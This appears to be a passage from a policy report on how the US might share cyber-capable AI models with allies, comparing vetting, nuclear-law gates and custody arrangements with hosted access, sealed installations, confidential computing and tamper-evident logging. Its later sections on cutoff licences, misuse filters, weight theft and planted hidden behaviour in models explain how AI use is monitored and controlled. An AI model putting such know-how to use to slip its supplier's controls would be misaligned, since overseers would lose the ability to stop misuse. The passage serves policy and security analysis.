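An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which proves citizenship. With business customers, it may not even know who made a request. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so foreign staff and contractors can use a controlled model indirectly. For example, if an Indian engineer at a hospital in Boston reports a software fault and an automated agent uses the model to find the cause, the engineer may have caused a breach of the order without knowing that the hospital uses the model.

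A person's nationality also depends on which export rules apply. The Commerce Department's ordinary rules treat permanent residents of the United States much like citizens, and classify other people by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The American rules on military technology also count citizenships a person used to hold. An engineer who gave up Iranian citizenship to become Canadian would count as Canadian under Commerce's rules, but as both Canadian and Iranian under the military ones.

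The government's partial retreat on June 26 points to a more workable rule. In the letter quoted by Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of organizations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then had to check whether an organization was approved instead of determining the citizenship of everyone who worked there. But Lutnick could change the list at any time, so approved organizations could not count on keeping access.

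If a government still wanted to exclude certain nationalities, an employer could check each person's documents once and link the result to their login. Every automated agent would have to act under a named person's login, so that the hospital in Boston would know for whom the agent was using the model. The government would also have to define nationality and give companies time to prepare. This would be feasible for a few hundred organizations with restricted access, but very burdensome for a public product like Fable 5, because every user would have to show a passport.

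### What citizenship can and can't tell a supplier

Citizenship has some value as a warning sign. A government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, especially through relatives at home, and China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese citizens and organizations to support intelligence work. The supplier state can also investigate and prosecute its own citizens more easily than people overseas.

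But a ban on foreigners also excludes many trustworthy defenders. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to lift the June order, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They argued that taking away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly. They also argued that the Mythos models were not uniquely good at finding or exploiting flaws. Some signatories came from companies that may use these models, so they had an interest in the outcome, but Anthropic's later tests of weaker models support their second point.

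A citizenship requirement also does little to screen out insider threats. Simm was Estonian, Delisle was Canadian, and Fuchs had been a British subject for more than a year when he sailed for the United States. A rule that admitted only citizens of allied countries would have let in all three, and Ames would have passed even a rule that admitted only Americans.

The American rules on military technology offer a compromise. Since 2011 they have let an approved foreign company share unclassified military technology with regular employees of other nationalities if it screens them for substantial contacts with restricted countries, such as regular travel to those countries or continuing ties to their officials. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. A Dutch power company that screened its model users this way could admit a Chinese-born engineer who had no such contacts, and would have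 grounds to refuse a Dutch-born colleague who regularly met Chinese officials.

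## Legal gates: how nuclear law decides which ally qualifies

A partner can pass every security check and still not get a secret, because officials must first decide that its country is eligible. For most American intelligence, they decide this under the executive branch's own rules. For nuclear weapons secrets, Congress set the conditions by law, and a president can't waive them for an ally. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes that establish a program to restrict information.

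### From partnership to prohibition

In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Britain could not afford to build one during the war, so it moved the work to the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed on the terms in Quebec on August 19, 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling third parties about it (*Quebec Agreement*, 1943, reproduced by Atomic Archive).

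Even then, the two countries shared some kinds of information more freely than others. Members of their Combined Policy Committee could discuss the whole project, and scientists could exchange research with colleagues in the same field. But the committee had to approve separate arrangements for sharing information on how to design and run the large plants needed to make bombs in quantity. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it.

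Congress had approved none of this. In November 1945 the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation", and soon disagreed about what that meant. Arneson recounts the dispute in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper. Attlee wanted help with plutonium reactors and argued that Britain had earned it by giving up its own wartime projects. Truman replied that the phrase covered basic science, not designs for plants. American officials also thought reactors in Britain would be too exposed in a future war. Talks in the committee broke down in the spring of 1946.

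That August, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. It also created the category of "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing their fuel, regardless of who had produced the data. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. An international agreement could override the Act only if the Senate or Congress approved it, so the promises made at Quebec and Hyde Park did not override it. Many in Congress did not know about those promises. State Department minutes record Dean Acheson, a senior official there, telling the British and Canadians that the administration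 might have to inform congressional committees of the wartime arrangements.

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under a deal from July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and it piled up in Britain while the larger American program ran short. In January 1948 they agreed that the United States would get most of the ore. In return, the two countries would exchange information in nine areas, within the limits of American law. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and Britain lost its say over American use of the bomb. Arneson acknowledges that the United States then shared less than Britain wanted. Britain tested its own bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952.

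### How Congress reopened the exchange

Congress first loosened the ban with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed exchanges on reactors and nuclear fuel, but not on weapon design, under three conditions. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the program, had to agree unanimously and be satisfied with the recipient's security. The president, after advice from the National Security Council, had to find in writing that the arrangement would substantially promote American security and not endanger it. A congressional committee then had to receive 30 days' notice.

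The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also let the Pentagon share information that allies needed for planning and training, but not important details of how to design or make a weapon's nuclear parts. Britain signed an agreement on those terms in 1955.

The larger change followed Britain's work on the hydrogen bomb. The British Academy's *Chronology* lists a first British thermonuclear test in May 1957 that reached only 30% of its intended power. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on October 4. On October 24, President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law, two weeks before Britain's first successful megaton test on November 8. This timing suggests that alarm at Soviet progress probably mattered as much as British skill.

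Congress passed the amendments in June 1958, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959) states that both countries had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". They agreed to share information for defense planning, as well as weapon designs when the supplier judged that the other country needed them to improve its own weapons. Neither could give the other a complete weapon. The agreement is still in force, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) compiles the amendments up to July 2024.

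### The gate in the present Act

Under section 141, U.S. law still prohibits exchanging restricted data with other nations except as section 144 allows. An ally that wants American design information to improve its own warheads must go through five stages.

1. **Eligibility.** Under section 144(c) in the U.S. Code, the ally must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense under an international arrangement. It must need the information to improve its weapons, and it must already have made substantial progress in developing them. The Act does not define substantial progress. In 1958 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained that a few tests would not be enough. The ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own, with its own laboratories, factories and test site.

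2. **An agreement.** Section 123 in the U.S. Code requires a written agreement that states the scope, conditions and duration of the cooperation. The ally must guarantee that it won't let restricted data reach unauthorized people or leave its control without American consent.

3. **A presidential finding.** The president must determine in writing that the agreement "will promote, and will not constitute an unreasonable risk to," American defense and security. It is not enough for sharing to be harmless, because the United States must also gain from it.

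4. **Review by Congress.** The agreement goes to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses for 60 days of continuous session, a count that stops during longer recesses. It can then take effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of each house. Until 1985 they needed only a simple majority in each, through a type of resolution that a president can't veto. Congress changed the rule after the Supreme Court found such resolutions unconstitutional.

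5. **A decision on what to share.** An agreement doesn't release any secrets by itself. The president must also find that sharing the particular data meets the same test of benefit and risk, a power that presidents have delegated to the secretaries of defense and energy. Section 91 in the U.S. Code sets a similar condition for each arrangement to transfer weapon parts or nuclear material.

The Mutual Defence Agreement repeats the ban on onward transfer but lets Britain share American information with a third country if the United States has told Britain that it has already given that country the same information.

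Amendments to these agreements must also go before Congress. On May 7, 1959, the British prime minister told Parliament about a new amendment that would have to lie before Congress for 60 days, according to Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)* (1959). In June 2004 President George W. Bush sent Congress another amendment with a written determination, which the Acronym Institute (2004) reproduces. Congress rarely blocks these agreements, but a president can no longer make one in secret, as Roosevelt did.

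### A narrower category for NATO

Most allies have no nuclear weapons and can't pass the substantial progress test. Section 144(b) doesn't require them to pass it, but offers them less information. The United States may give an ally, or a regional defense organization it belongs to, the restricted data needed to make defense plans, train personnel, assess enemies' nuclear abilities and develop compatible delivery systems. The ally must still contribute to mutual defense, and the president must still make a finding.

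NATO's members signed an agreement of this kind in June 1964. It allows an air force to learn how to carry an American bomb safely and a civil defense planner to learn what a Soviet bomb would do to a city, but neither can get designs for the purpose of building a bomb. NATO marks the information ATOMAL and requires separate approval to read it, as with compartmented information.

| What the ally would receive | Section | Must it already have made substantial progress on nuclear weapons? |
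|---|---|---|
| Civilian reactor technology | 144(a) | No |
| Information for planning, training, assessing enemies and compatible delivery systems | 144(b) | No |
| Weapon design information | 144(c) | Yes |
| Designs for military reactors, such as those in submarines | 144(c) | No |
| Nonnuclear parts of nuclear weapons, and nuclear material for weapons | 91(c) | Yes |

The law therefore grades information by what the recipient could do with it. For cyber-capable models, the equivalent of the NATO category would be findings, patches and perhaps hosted access for defensive work, while weights would be treated like weapon designs. But the line is less clear for models than for nuclear weapons. Knowing a bomb's blast radius doesn't help much in building one, whereas a tool that finds flaws in an ally's own network can also find them in someone else's.

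### Did exclusion cause the British bomb?

If the 1946 Act pushed Britain into building a bomb, that is a warning against shutting allies out of AI models. FutureLearn, an online course provider, says the Act left Britain with "no choice" but to build its own deterrent. The timing gives this claim some support, since Attlee and five other ministers authorized work on atomic weapons on January 8, 1947, five months after Truman signed the Act. Brown also links the decision to the Act, along with the failure to reach an international agreement at the United Nations. Margaret Gowing, the British program's official historian, argued that Britain had to make a bomb itself to be sure of having a deterrent, since NATO did not yet exist. *What's the Context?* (2022), by a British government historian, quotes her judgment.

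But Britain had started earlier. Attlee told colleagues in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. Officials were making contingency plans for plutonium production by September, and ministers authorized a reactor to make it in December, eight months before the Act and only a month after Truman had signed the promise of full cooperation. The British program was also one of the reasons Americans became reluctant to share.

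Britain had reasons to want its own bomb that more American help would not have removed. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* lists insurance in case the United States stopped protecting western Europe, and influence over Washington in a crisis. In October 1946 two economic ministers objected that Britain couldn't afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, answered that Britain had to have the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and prevailed. The two ministers were not included in the January 1947 meeting that approved the weapon.

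The best evidence of what Britain would have done with more help comes from 1949, when the Americans offered to supply bombs if Britain cut back its own program. Although this would have armed Britain sooner, its chiefs of staff rejected the terms because they thought a first-class power should not depend on others for such a weapon. They made a counteroffer, but American opposition and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ended the talks.

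Exclusion probably did not cause the British program, but it made the program more expensive because British scientists had to rediscover what their American colleagues already knew. It also weakened the case of any minister who wanted to rely on the United States. Similarly, losing access to someone else's AI model may not make an ally want its own, but an ally that already wants one will find the expense easier to justify.

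### What the substantial progress test rewarded

The test makes sense as a way to limit the spread of weapons. A country that already has a hydrogen bomb doesn't become a new nuclear power when it receives designs, but one with only a research reactor might. The test also gave American officials a reason to refuse most allies without calling any of them untrustworthy.

The drawback of this legal test is that a country has to build nuclear weapons before it can get help with them. British leaders understood this before Congress wrote it into law. In June 1954 the chiefs of staff told Churchill that a hydrogen bomb would let Britain "be on terms with the United States and Russia". The legal test also gave Britain a reason to keep its weapons. In September 1966, British ministers discussed whether American nuclear cooperation would continue if Britain gave up its nuclear capability.

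It is harder to show that the test led any country to start a program. Britain had the bomb before the test existed, and France was already well on the way to one. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and did not get an agreement like Britain's, so building a weapon did not guarantee help. The test did create an incentive, but it was probably weaker than the older motives of security and prestige.

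A similar test for AI would work badly because very few allies could show substantial progress in building cyber-capable models, and those that could would need American models least. A Belgian hospital has the same software flaws to fix whether or not Belgium can train a model. The test also would not limit the spread of these capabilities for long. A country that the United States refused nuclear cooperation in 1946 needed years and a plutonium reactor to catch up, but a country refused a closed model today can download an open one that is months behind.

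### The gates that exist for AI

The US government has used two gates for AI models in 2026, the June export order and Executive Order 14409, but neither provides what the Atomic Energy Act does.

| | Atomic Energy Act | June export order | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for allies | Contribution to mutual defense, plus substantial progress for weapon designs | None, since it covered all foreign nationals | None |
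| Finding | President, in writing | None published | None |
| Time limit | Agreement must state its duration | None published | Up to 30 days of early access for the US government, but no limit on an ally's wait |
| Review by Congress | 60 days of continuous session | None | None |

The executive order lets officials help choose "trusted partners" but does not define the term, so allies have no published criteria to meet. According to the Federal Register text, the order also creates no rights that anyone, including an ally, could enforce against the United States.

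Congress is considering stronger laws. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, covers three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. These provisions concern whether a developer may release a model at all. They don't set a test for allies, require a finding about a particular country, or give Congress a vote on sharing models with that country. But a regulator that can block a model could easily end up deciding which countries get it.

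### What a statute would add, and how long it would take

A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would set out what allies must do to qualify. It would also require the president to sign a justification for sharing and defend it to Congress. An agreement under such a law could protect the partner from being cut off without notice, as Anthropic's foreign users were in June 2026. The Mutual Defence Agreement, for example, lets either country end the exchange of information on its own only at fixed intervals and with a year's notice.

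The law would also have to bind private companies. The 1946 Act did this by restricting a whole field of knowledge and giving the government ownership of nearly all plants that could produce bomb fuel. Few people propose that for AI. A narrower statute could require developers to get approval before sending weights abroad, but leave them free to sell safeguarded access.

The length of the delay depends on what Congress reviews. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 84 days later. If Congress had needed 60 days to review each model and had taken no recess, allies would have received Mythos 5 on August 8, only 24 days before Mythos 5.1 came out. In practice, the July and August recesses would have delayed access until at least September 1.

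Under nuclear law, Congress reviews the agreement with the ally and officials decide later what to share under it, which avoids most of this delay. An AI statute could likewise let Congress approve a country and a type of access once, and let an official add each new model within days. Congress can also shorten its own review. It cut the period to 30 days for agreements submitted in 1958, and the Mutual Defence Agreement took effect 32 days after it was signed.

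The statute would still need a way to choose allies. Congress could name them, as it does in the law on the National Technology and Industrial Base, the group of countries whose defense industries the United States treats as partly its own. Breaking Defense's *Build A 'Five Eyes' For Military Tech Sharing* notes that Congress added Britain and Australia in 2016, when Canada was already a member. It has since added New Zealand, so the group now matches the Five Eyes. A list is quick to apply, but it sets no criteria that a country left off it, such as Japan or the Netherlands, could work to meet. Being on the list also doesn't guarantee access. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, complained in the same article that export controls still obstructed work with these allies while covering technology that rivals could easily get elsewhere.

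A better test would reward the behavior the supplier wants. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its military trade with Britain and Australia from licensing, after finding that their export controls were comparable to its own. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation be allowed to import advanced AI chips. A country could pass either test by improving its controls, without first building the technology the supplier wants to keep from spreading. For cyber-capable models, Congress could ask whether an ally protects what it receives, reports leaks and fixes flaws quickly. A small ally could meet those conditions, though it might need financial help.

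## Use without possession

An ally can receive American help with nuclear weapons without holding them. Since the 1950s the United States has trained allied pilots to drop bombs that American troops guard, and it supplies Britain with missiles that must return to the United States for maintenance. The ally gains a capability it could not easily build, while the supplier keeps some power to stop its use. Developers and the supplier state could share an AI model with allies in similar ways.

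### Allied aircraft, American bombs

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of American nuclear bombs in Europe at about 100. An earlier survey, *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), places them at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. All but Turkey had their own aircraft at the bases to deliver the bombs. At the Belgian base, the bombs are in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. A US Air Force squadron guards and maintains them, and would hand them to the Belgian air force only on orders.

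According to NATO, the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of these weapons. But the host government has a veto too, because it can keep its aircraft on the ground.

Some Cold War weapons had this double veto built in. Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles until 1963, and launching one took two keys. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Oxford Research Group's *ORG Explains 5* notes that all three British services used American-owned nuclear weapons under such "dual-key" arrangements.

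American custody was often weaker than it looked. In 1960 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO's nuclear bases and found that some allies could have launched the weapons on their own, especially from aircraft ready for immediate takeoff. Representative Chet Holifield later told a closed hearing of the committee (1962) that the United States had "just a token custody". He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. At one base, officers relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

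### The locks of 1962

President John F. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until plans for better controls were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces would use. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains the order and the advice it was based on, from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Most aircraft bombs and longer-range warheads would get an electromechanical lock that kept them from working until someone entered a numerical code. On bombs that could not easily take this lock, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, at a cost of about $23 million.

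Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, from easiest to hardest:

1. Stop a deranged individual from firing the weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using the weapon without permission in a crisis.
4. Make the weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

He thought the available locks would help with the first and deter the third, but could not fully achieve the fourth, which would require the weapon to destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

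The military's main objection was that a lock could also stop authorized use. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that a nuclear explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut communications, leaving American troops with weapons they could not fire. Wiesner answered that commanders at any level could hold the code. In an emergency they could even give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, though control would then be no stronger than before.

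Kristensen and colleagues repeat a claim by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that the code was "00000000" until 1977. Blair's claim was about long-range missiles in the United States, and the Air Force has denied it, so it is weak evidence about the bombs in Europe.

### Skybolt and the Trident pool

Britain wanted weapons it could fire without American permission but still depended on the United States to supply them. In 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to supply Skybolt, an air-launched missile, and Britain canceled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration canceled Skybolt, which was expensive and had failed its early tests. Some British politicians suspected that Washington wanted to end Britain's independent force. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met Kennedy in Nassau that December and obtained Polaris, a submarine-launched missile,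 instead. In return he assigned the British submarines to NATO, except when Britain's supreme national interests were at stake.

Trident replaced Polaris in the 1990s, and sources disagree about who owns Britain's missiles. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) says Britain purchased them, and a British defense ministry text, reproduced as Acronym Institute's *The Expected Life of the Trident System*, uses the word "procured". But according to SIPRI's *The United Kingdom*, Britain leases them from a pool of 58 that it shares with the US Navy. The most likely explanation is that Britain paid for a number of missiles without owning any particular ones. UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent* reports that missiles not at sea stay in a common stock at Kings Bay, Georgia, where they are also maintained.

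Britain makes its own warheads, although it buys their protective casings from the United States. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* states that only the prime minister can authorize their use. The missiles navigate by the stars and onboard instruments, so the United States could not disable them by switching off GPS. A British submarine does not need a code from Washington to launch its missiles. Its commander carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

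The British government therefore had grounds to call Trident "fully operationally independent of the US" in *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (UK government, 2006). But this covers only Britain's ability to launch the missiles today. The Trident Commission, an independent cross-party inquiry, estimated in 2014 that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, Britain could probably keep the force working for months rather than years.

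Politicians still disagree about whether Britain should accept this dependence on American missiles. In *A state in denial*, Plesch (2008) quotes a parliamentary committee that wanted Britain to decide how much dependence it would tolerate in Trident's successor. The Liberal Democrats' *Britain’s nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It’s time to change that* argues that the missiles are usable only as long as the American president cooperates. In *Britain’s Nuclear Subservience*, Dombey recounts how the party's leader, Ed Davey, pressed Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to choose between leasing new American missiles and building British ones. Starmer replied that Davey did not know what a British missile would cost or how it would work. Chatham House considers French missiles a possible alternative, but they might not fit British submarines, and Britain would then depend on France.

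### Sealed reactors for Australia

Under AUKUS, a defense partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build others to a largely British design. The reactors will arrive as complete, welded units with enough fuel for the submarine's whole life, so Australian crews can run them without ever opening them to refuel. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and without plants for that work it could not turn the fuel into a bomb.

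The seal protects the suppliers' design secrets and makes it harder to divert fuel, but it doesn't let the suppliers switch off a submarine at sea. Their strongest control comes before delivery, when the US president must certify to Congress that selling the submarines will not degrade the US Navy's undersea forces. The United States could therefore decide that it can't spare the submarines after Australia has spent years training crews and building a base.

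### The F-35's software

Several allies helped pay for the F-35, an American fighter jet that depends heavily on software. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the program unless it got the technology to operate and maintain its aircraft independently. Britain and the United States reached an agreement that year, but in 2009 an American program official said that no partner would receive the source code. Instead, partners helped staff laboratories in Florida that prepare mission data files, which tell the aircraft how to recognize enemy radars and missiles. Israel negotiated an exception that lets it install some of its own systems.

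Partners also objected to the logistics system, which automatically sent information about their aircraft to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in Texas. Maintenance records can reveal how often a country flies and which aircraft are out of service. Lockheed later added a filter that lets each country review and block outgoing data.

In March 2025, after European politicians asked whether Washington could disable their jets remotely, the Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no "kill switch". An ally would still struggle to keep the jets useful for long without American spare parts and software updates.

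| Arrangement | Who holds it | Who can use it | Who can inspect it | Who can stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs in Europe | A US unit on an allied base | Allied pilots, once the president releases the bombs | The United States | Either government |
| British Trident | The Royal Navy, with the missiles not at sea in Georgia | Britain | Britain for warheads, the United States for missile servicing | Britain at once, the United States gradually |
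| AUKUS reactors, as planned | Australia | Australia | The suppliers know the design, and Australia was still negotiating international inspections in 2025 | Australia at once, the suppliers mainly before delivery |
| F-35 | The partner's air force | The partner | The partner for the aircraft, the United States for the source code | The partner at once, the United States gradually |

### Four ways to host a model

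Partners' access to Mythos and Astra in 2026 has been hosted access, which the supplier can end within minutes.

A second possibility is for the supplier to install locked computers in the partner's own data center that run the model but don't let anyone copy its weights. Less restricted versions already exist. Google sells a version of its cloud, including its Gemini models, that runs without an internet connection, and NATO's communications agency ordered such a cloud in November 2025 for a training center. OpenAI installed models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos in 2025. Neither example shows that a developer would install a permissive cyber version of its model abroad.

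Third, the two countries could staff a facility together, as Australia and the United States do at Pine Gap, an intelligence base in central Australia. The partner's specialists would run the searches, and the supplier's staff would maintain the machines. A rule that nobody enters the server room alone would make it harder for either side to copy the weights or read the other's files.

Finally, the supplier could transfer the weights. The closest nuclear equivalent would be handing over a complete weapon, which even the Mutual Defence Agreement does not allow.

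| | Hosted access | Sealed installation | Joint facility | Transfer of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk that someone steals the weights | Lowest, since there is no new copy | Higher, since the partner controls the building | Higher, but both sides watch the machines | Highest |
| Logging | The host can log everything | On site, with agreed extracts for the supplier | Both sides can check on site | Up to the partner |
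| Secrecy of the partner's data | Weakest | Strong if nothing leaves the site | Depends on what the supplier's staff can see | Strongest |
| Speed of cutoff | Minutes | When the license expires, or sooner if the link works | Minutes, if the partner doesn't interfere | No reliable cutoff |
| If the link to the supplier fails | Access ends | Works until the license expires | Works while the staff stay | Keeps working |

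The supplier of a sealed installation would have to decide how long the model can run without a new license, a problem much like deciding where to keep the code for a nuclear weapon. Suppose the machine constantly renews a seven-day license. The partner could keep using the model for a week without a connection, which matters because an enemy might cut undersea cables and attack hospitals at the same time. But a partner that turned hostile could also disconnect the machine and misuse the model for a week. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest range, so a week is enough for about ten such attacks in a row. A one-hour license would give the supplier much better control, but a broken cable would leave the partner without the model within an hour.

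Partners also face the risk that a supplier may drop a product for its own reasons, as happened with Skybolt. A developer could likewise retire a model because few customers still use it. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should build enough leverage to guarantee long-term access to advanced AI. This would have to include access to a replacement of similar quality, because a guarantee tied to a particular model could soon be worth very little.

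### Controls from the RUSI taskforce

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, published a detailed set of controls for giving outsiders access to closed models in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It covers access for companies and independent researchers who test models, not for allied states that want to use them, but many of the security problems are the same.

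The taskforce distinguishes three levels of access. At the first, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. The second adds partial access to the model's internal workings or the ability to train it further, and the third gives full access, including to the weights. Even the first level carries a medium risk of model theft, because someone could use a large number of answers to train an imitation. The risk is high when someone can read the weights.

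The taskforce's ratings for access to the computers that run a model are the most relevant to a sealed installation. It rates the risk of theft as medium, but rates as high the risks of stolen credentials and of access that continues after it should have ended. It calls this kind of access the "hardest to detect and revoke". The ratings are expert judgments, and the taskforce describes them as indicative.

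Its proposed controls include environments from which nobody can export files, reviews of session logs, hardware security keys, and credentials that expire automatically. Contracts would require the tester to destroy data afterward and to report breaches. For a sealed installation at, say, a Dutch ministry, these could become a fairly specific set of terms:

- The machine has no general internet connection, and its software can release reports and patches but not weights.
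- Each analyst logs in with a personal hardware key, and access ends automatically when the project does.
- Dutch and American officials review the session logs together on site.
- The ministry reports any suspected breach within a fixed number of hours.
- When the agreement ends, both sides watch technicians erase the machine.

A tester usually brings few secrets of its own, so most of the taskforce's controls protect the developer from the tester. A ministry would also need controls that protect its secrets from the developer.

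### What the host can see

To find flaws in a power grid's control software, a model needs the source code or a connection to the network. It may also need a network map, the firewall settings and a list of machines the operator can't update. With ordinary hosted access, all of this reaches the host's computers in readable form, and the model's answers are a list of ways to attack the grid. A partner that uses hosted access to find its worst weaknesses therefore also shows them to a foreign company, which must obey a government that spies on other countries.

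The host has good reason to monitor the partner's requests, since a defender's requests can resemble an attacker's. Keeping them all secret would remove much of the supplier's protection against misuse, but full monitoring would expose the partner. The F-35 filter eased a similar conflict because a manufacturer needs only some of the data to supply spare parts. Separating the necessary data is harder for a model, because the details that show whether a request is legitimate are often the ones the partner wants to hide.

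Even if the computers are in the partner's country, American authorities may still be able to obtain the partner's data if an American company can read it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets them require a company to hand over data it controls, including data stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French data to American authorities without French approval.

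### What encryption can settle

Ordinary encryption protects data on its way to the host and on disk, but not from the computer that runs the model, which has to decrypt a request to process it. Fully homomorphic encryption would let that computer process data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for a model of this size.

Confidential computing is more practical. It uses special hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, where even the host's administrators should not be able to read it. Before sending anything, the partner checks which software the chip is running. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. If the fingerprint matches a version the partner has approved, the partner encrypts its request so that only that software can read it.

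Britain had trouble making this kind of comparison for equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A center that Huawei funded and the NCSC oversaw examined the company's source code, but in 2018 the center's oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because the center couldn't confirm that British networks were running the code it had examined. A signed fingerprint would help with that, but it can't show that a model is harmless. The taskforce warns that someone with deep access could plant hidden behavior in a model, and nobody can yet examine a large model's weights well enough to rule this out.

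Confidential computing also works less well against whoever has the machine. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The same technique could undermine the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server. The supplier has it under hosted access and could try to extract the partner's secrets, while the partner has it with a sealed installation and could try to extract the supplier's weights. The main chip designers are also American companies, so a partner that distrusts Washington would still depend partly on them for protection.

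A compromise is to run the misuse filters inside the protected area too. The supplier would see an alert only when a filter caught something, and the two sides would agree beforehand on what each alert contained. An alert such as "Possible attack on an unapproved target" would reveal much less than the whole conversation. The host could still see when and how heavily the partner used the model, and a sudden burst of requests might suggest that the partner was under attack.

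The partner could keep the complete log itself. To stop anyone from rewriting it later, the software can link each entry to the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H computes a fingerprint, and hᵢ is the fingerprint after entry i. If the partner sends only the latest fingerprint to the supplier each day, the supplier learns nothing useful about the entries. But an inspector who later reads the log can detect a change to any old entry, because the change will produce a different fingerprint. The method can't prove that the software recorded everything in the first place, or that a test that looked authorized was defensive. The supplier also needs the partner's permission to read the log, and a partner that had misused the model would be the most likely to refuse.

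A partner may therefore prefer to check its most secret systems with a weaker open model on its own computers. The partner would miss some flaws that Mythos or Astra would find, but it wouldn't have to show the systems to a foreign host, and nobody else could switch the model off.

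## Limiting the damage from leaks

Vetting and custody rules sometimes fail, so a supplier also has to plan for leaks. The harm depends largely on what leaks. Attackers can use a stolen hacking tool to disrupt hospitals within weeks, whereas a stolen diplomatic cable can embarrass a government for years.

### Leaked documents

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 260,000 State Department cables and 90,000 intelligence reports in 2010. She had access to SIPRNET, a network that most allied officers in Iraq could not use. It had 400,000 to 500,000 Pentagon users, and much of its data had little or no access control, according to *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011). Senator Susan Collins complained that the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months, while her credit card company could spot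 an odd purchase almost instantly. The authorities learned of the leak after nearly four months, when a hacker Manning had confided in reported her.

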